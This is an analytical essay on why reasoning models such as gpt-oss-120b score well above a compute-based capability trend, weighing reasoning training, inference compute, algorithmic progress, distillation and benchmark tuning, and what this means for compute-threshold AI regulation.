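In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, and disclosed that its training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates this at about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. Extrapolating from Llama 3.1 405B at the average within-family slope (9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute) gives a predicted score of 120.8. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.7, almost 20 points higher. A twofold error in the compute estimate would change the prediction by less than 3 points, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as reasoning training, long answers, a year of better algorithms, data from other models or tuning to the tests.

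### The size of reasoning training

If a compute figure leaves out a lot of reinforcement learning, the model's residual will look too large. The first reasoning models used little compute for reinforcement learning, so omitting it would have had little effect. Epoch AI estimates that turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, on top of 3.4 × 10^24 for V3. This 18% increase in compute accounts for about a tenth of R1's lead over V3. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning cost around $1 million, while leading developers often spend tens of millions of dollars on pretraining a single model.

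In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025), Josh You expected the fast growth in reasoning training compute to end around 2026, because a few more tenfold increases would bring it level with the largest pretraining runs. OpenAI had used about ten times as much reasoning training compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier, while total training compute at the frontier was growing only about fourfold a year. A remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that reasoning training had reached about 5 × 10^23 FLOP per model by January 2025, while the largest pretraining runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

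Developers have published little since then about how much compute they use for reasoning training. Epoch AI assumes that Grok 4's reasoning training used between 10% and 100% of its pretraining compute, and takes the upper figure from a slide that xAI showed at the launch. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it assumes between 1% and 100% of the original K2's compute. Even the upper limits would not explain the increases in score. They would double each model's compute, which is worth 2.8 points at the average slope, but Grok 4 scores 7.8 points above Grok 3, and K2 Thinking scores 5.5 points above K2.

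Uncounted FLOP therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Reasoning training seems to have raised scores far more per FLOP than additional pretraining would have.

Record scores rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or more than 13 points a year, without the slowdown that You's forecast might suggest. Either reasoning training kept growing quickly or other improvements made up the difference, which You had considered possible.

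### Compute spent on answers

Longer reasoning raises a model's score without adding to its training compute. Running the same model at two settings measures this effect most clearly. In Epoch's autumn 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4.4 points higher with a budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens than without extended reasoning. At the average slope, that gain would otherwise have taken about three times as much training compute.

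OpenAI also offers "Pro" versions of its models, which spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists five of them alongside the standard versions:

| Model | Standard | Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | 161.71 | 3.04 |

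Pro versions score higher than standard versions in all five comparisons, and the recent gaps are larger, though no single gap exceeds the uncertainty in the scores. The gaps understate the total effect of inference compute because the standard versions already reason at length. Pro versions set five of the 13 records on Epoch's trend line for reasoning models.

Comparisons at a fixed number of tokens are rarer. *How well does RL scale*, an essay on the returns to reinforcement learning, compares how many tokens OpenAI's models need to reach the same score. The step from o1 to o3, with its tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. The essay estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. On two benchmarks, o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to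 match GPT-5. This is weak support for the pattern, because the essay uses the pattern to infer how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had.

Ho and Berg attribute half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain to training and half to extended thinking, which probably gives training too much credit. On MATH Level 5, 3.7 Sonnet's score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, and 3.5 Sonnet's score is only slightly below that line. 3.7 Sonnet would therefore have had only a small advantage on this test if both models had written the same number of tokens.

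Training and inference are hard to separate because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of thought well. Adding inference compute to the horizontal axis would shrink the gap, but it would not show that this training was unimportant.

### A year of better algorithms

Ho and colleagues estimate that the intercept b rises by 0.297 of their capability units a year among frontier models. With their average slope of 0.168, this gives

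yearly reduction in compute = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a new model should score about 7 ECI points more than a year-old model trained with the same compute. A trend line fitted to older models will therefore increasingly underestimate new models' scores, even if the new models aren't trained to reason. Since gpt-oss-120b came out a year after Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary progress could explain about 7 of its 20 extra points.

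The range around the estimate runs from 1 to 50 times a year, or roughly 2 to 12 ECI points. Much of this uncertainty comes from the slope. The LLaMA 2 slope gives a fourfold yearly reduction, while the lower LLaMA 3.1 slope gives a twentyfold one.

Subtracting 7 points and crediting the remaining 13 to reasoning would also be wrong, because the yearly rate from Ho and colleagues probably already includes some of the effect of reasoning. They count reasoning as an algorithmic improvement, and every model in their data that set a record after October 2024 is a reasoning model.

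### Training on other models' outputs

Developers often do not disclose distillation, so Ho and colleagues could exclude only the distilled models they knew about. They suggest that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, and that developers trained many recent models on unknown amounts of synthetic data. Including the known distilled models changed the yearly reduction in compute only from sixfold to fivefold, so known distillation has little effect on the overall trend, but undisclosed distillation would affect both calculations.

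The effect could be large for individual models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o4-mini is unlikely to have used more than 10^25 FLOP. It scores 146.4, less than a point below o3, which OpenAI released on the same day. The Llama line gives at most 123.6 at that compute, so o4-mini scores at least 22.8 points higher. OpenAI probably trained such a small model partly on a larger model's outputs. If so, also counting the larger model's compute could raise the predicted score considerably, since a tenfold increase in compute would add 9 points.

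Distillation can also narrow the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Grok 3 did well on a 2025 mathematics competition even in its non-reasoning form. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that xAI trained it on reasoning models' outputs.

### Tuning to the benchmarks

Developers could also raise scores by preparing models for particular tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks created in 2024 or later into nine on which a major developer had published a score and ten on which none had. They estimated the models' capabilities separately from each set. The estimates were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 ECI points, on the benchmarks for which developers had published scores.

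Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large as this. Depending on which benchmark anchored the scale, the p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, so the difference is not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily miss a real effect, and 3 points would be almost half of R1's lead over V3. The result is also an average over all models, so it does not show whether reasoning models benefit more than others.

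It is easier to show that developers have targeted broad subject areas. Epoch AI notes that they have concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

### Does the timing fit?

If reasoning models caused the gap, progress should have sped up when they appeared, and Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines fit this. Record scores among reasoning models have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. But the two lines mostly cover different years, so any other improvement since 2024 would also make the later line steeper.

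In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025, without labelling any model as a reasoning model. The best fit has a break on 8 April 2024, where the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, about three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview.

This seems to count against reasoning as the cause, but the method may place the break too early. The two segments must meet, so they can't represent a sudden jump. The September 2026 trend lines do have a jump, with the reasoning line starting almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line on 12 September 2024. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. Connected segments could therefore put the break in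 spring 2024 even if reasoning models caused the entire acceleration.

The non-reasoning records are better evidence for an earlier change. They rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, but by 11.1 points over the following year. More than half of that rise had occurred by the end of September 2024, when reasoning models had been public for less than three weeks. GPT-4's 90% interval is about 9 points wide, so the first year may not have been as flat as it looks. Even so, reasoning training probably does not explain the whole acceleration.

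The break is also less certain than its exact date suggests. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their detection method reported one 38% of the time on average.

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of trend by how well each predicted later scores. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across three measures: ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and progressed two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. As Epoch warns, developers also increased inference compute and reinforcement learning at about the same time as models began to write out their reasoning, so timing alone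 can't separate the effects of these changes.

A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The result would be consistent with gains that depend on the kind of task and the resources available. However, this measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change in the trend.

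### What developers disclosed in late 2026

Pretraining has improved too. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) tracks how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measures this before reinforcement learning, so the change can't come from that training or from longer answers, but it could come from more compute or better algorithms. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so progress on other text may differ.

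At Anthropic, better algorithms seem to have mattered more than larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

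The disclosure implies a minimum residual for some models. The Llama line passes through 132.8 at 10^26 FLOP, and the lowest-scoring 2026 Claude model in the September table, Sonnet 4.6, scores 152.2. Any 2026 Claude model in the table that used less than 10^26 FLOP is therefore at least 19 points above the line. This gap can't come from leaving reinforcement learning out of the compute count, because Anthropic's total includes it. Inference compute and the compute used to produce synthetic data could still explain part of it.

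Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, even though those experiments do not count towards a model's own training compute.

The record score is now far above the old Llama line. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, at 162.5, and GPT-6 Astra has probably passed it since. The line reaches 162.5 only at about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 350 times Epoch's estimate of Grok 3's training compute.

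### Rules that use training compute

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need oversight, because regulators can estimate it before a model is finished. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that such laws largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable AI. More compute does raise scores within a model family, but the assumption holds much less well across years and developers. For example, gpt-oss-120b was trained with under 5 × 10^24 FLOP and outscores GPT-4.5, which used at least ten times as much compute.

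When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, it treated a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 instead, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the higher threshold could miss capable models, and that rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

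A lower threshold would cover more models now, but its effect would wear off as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 15 months. If it falls fiftyfold a year, the same drop would take about seven months. backslashN points out that the same problem affects proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train equally capable models.
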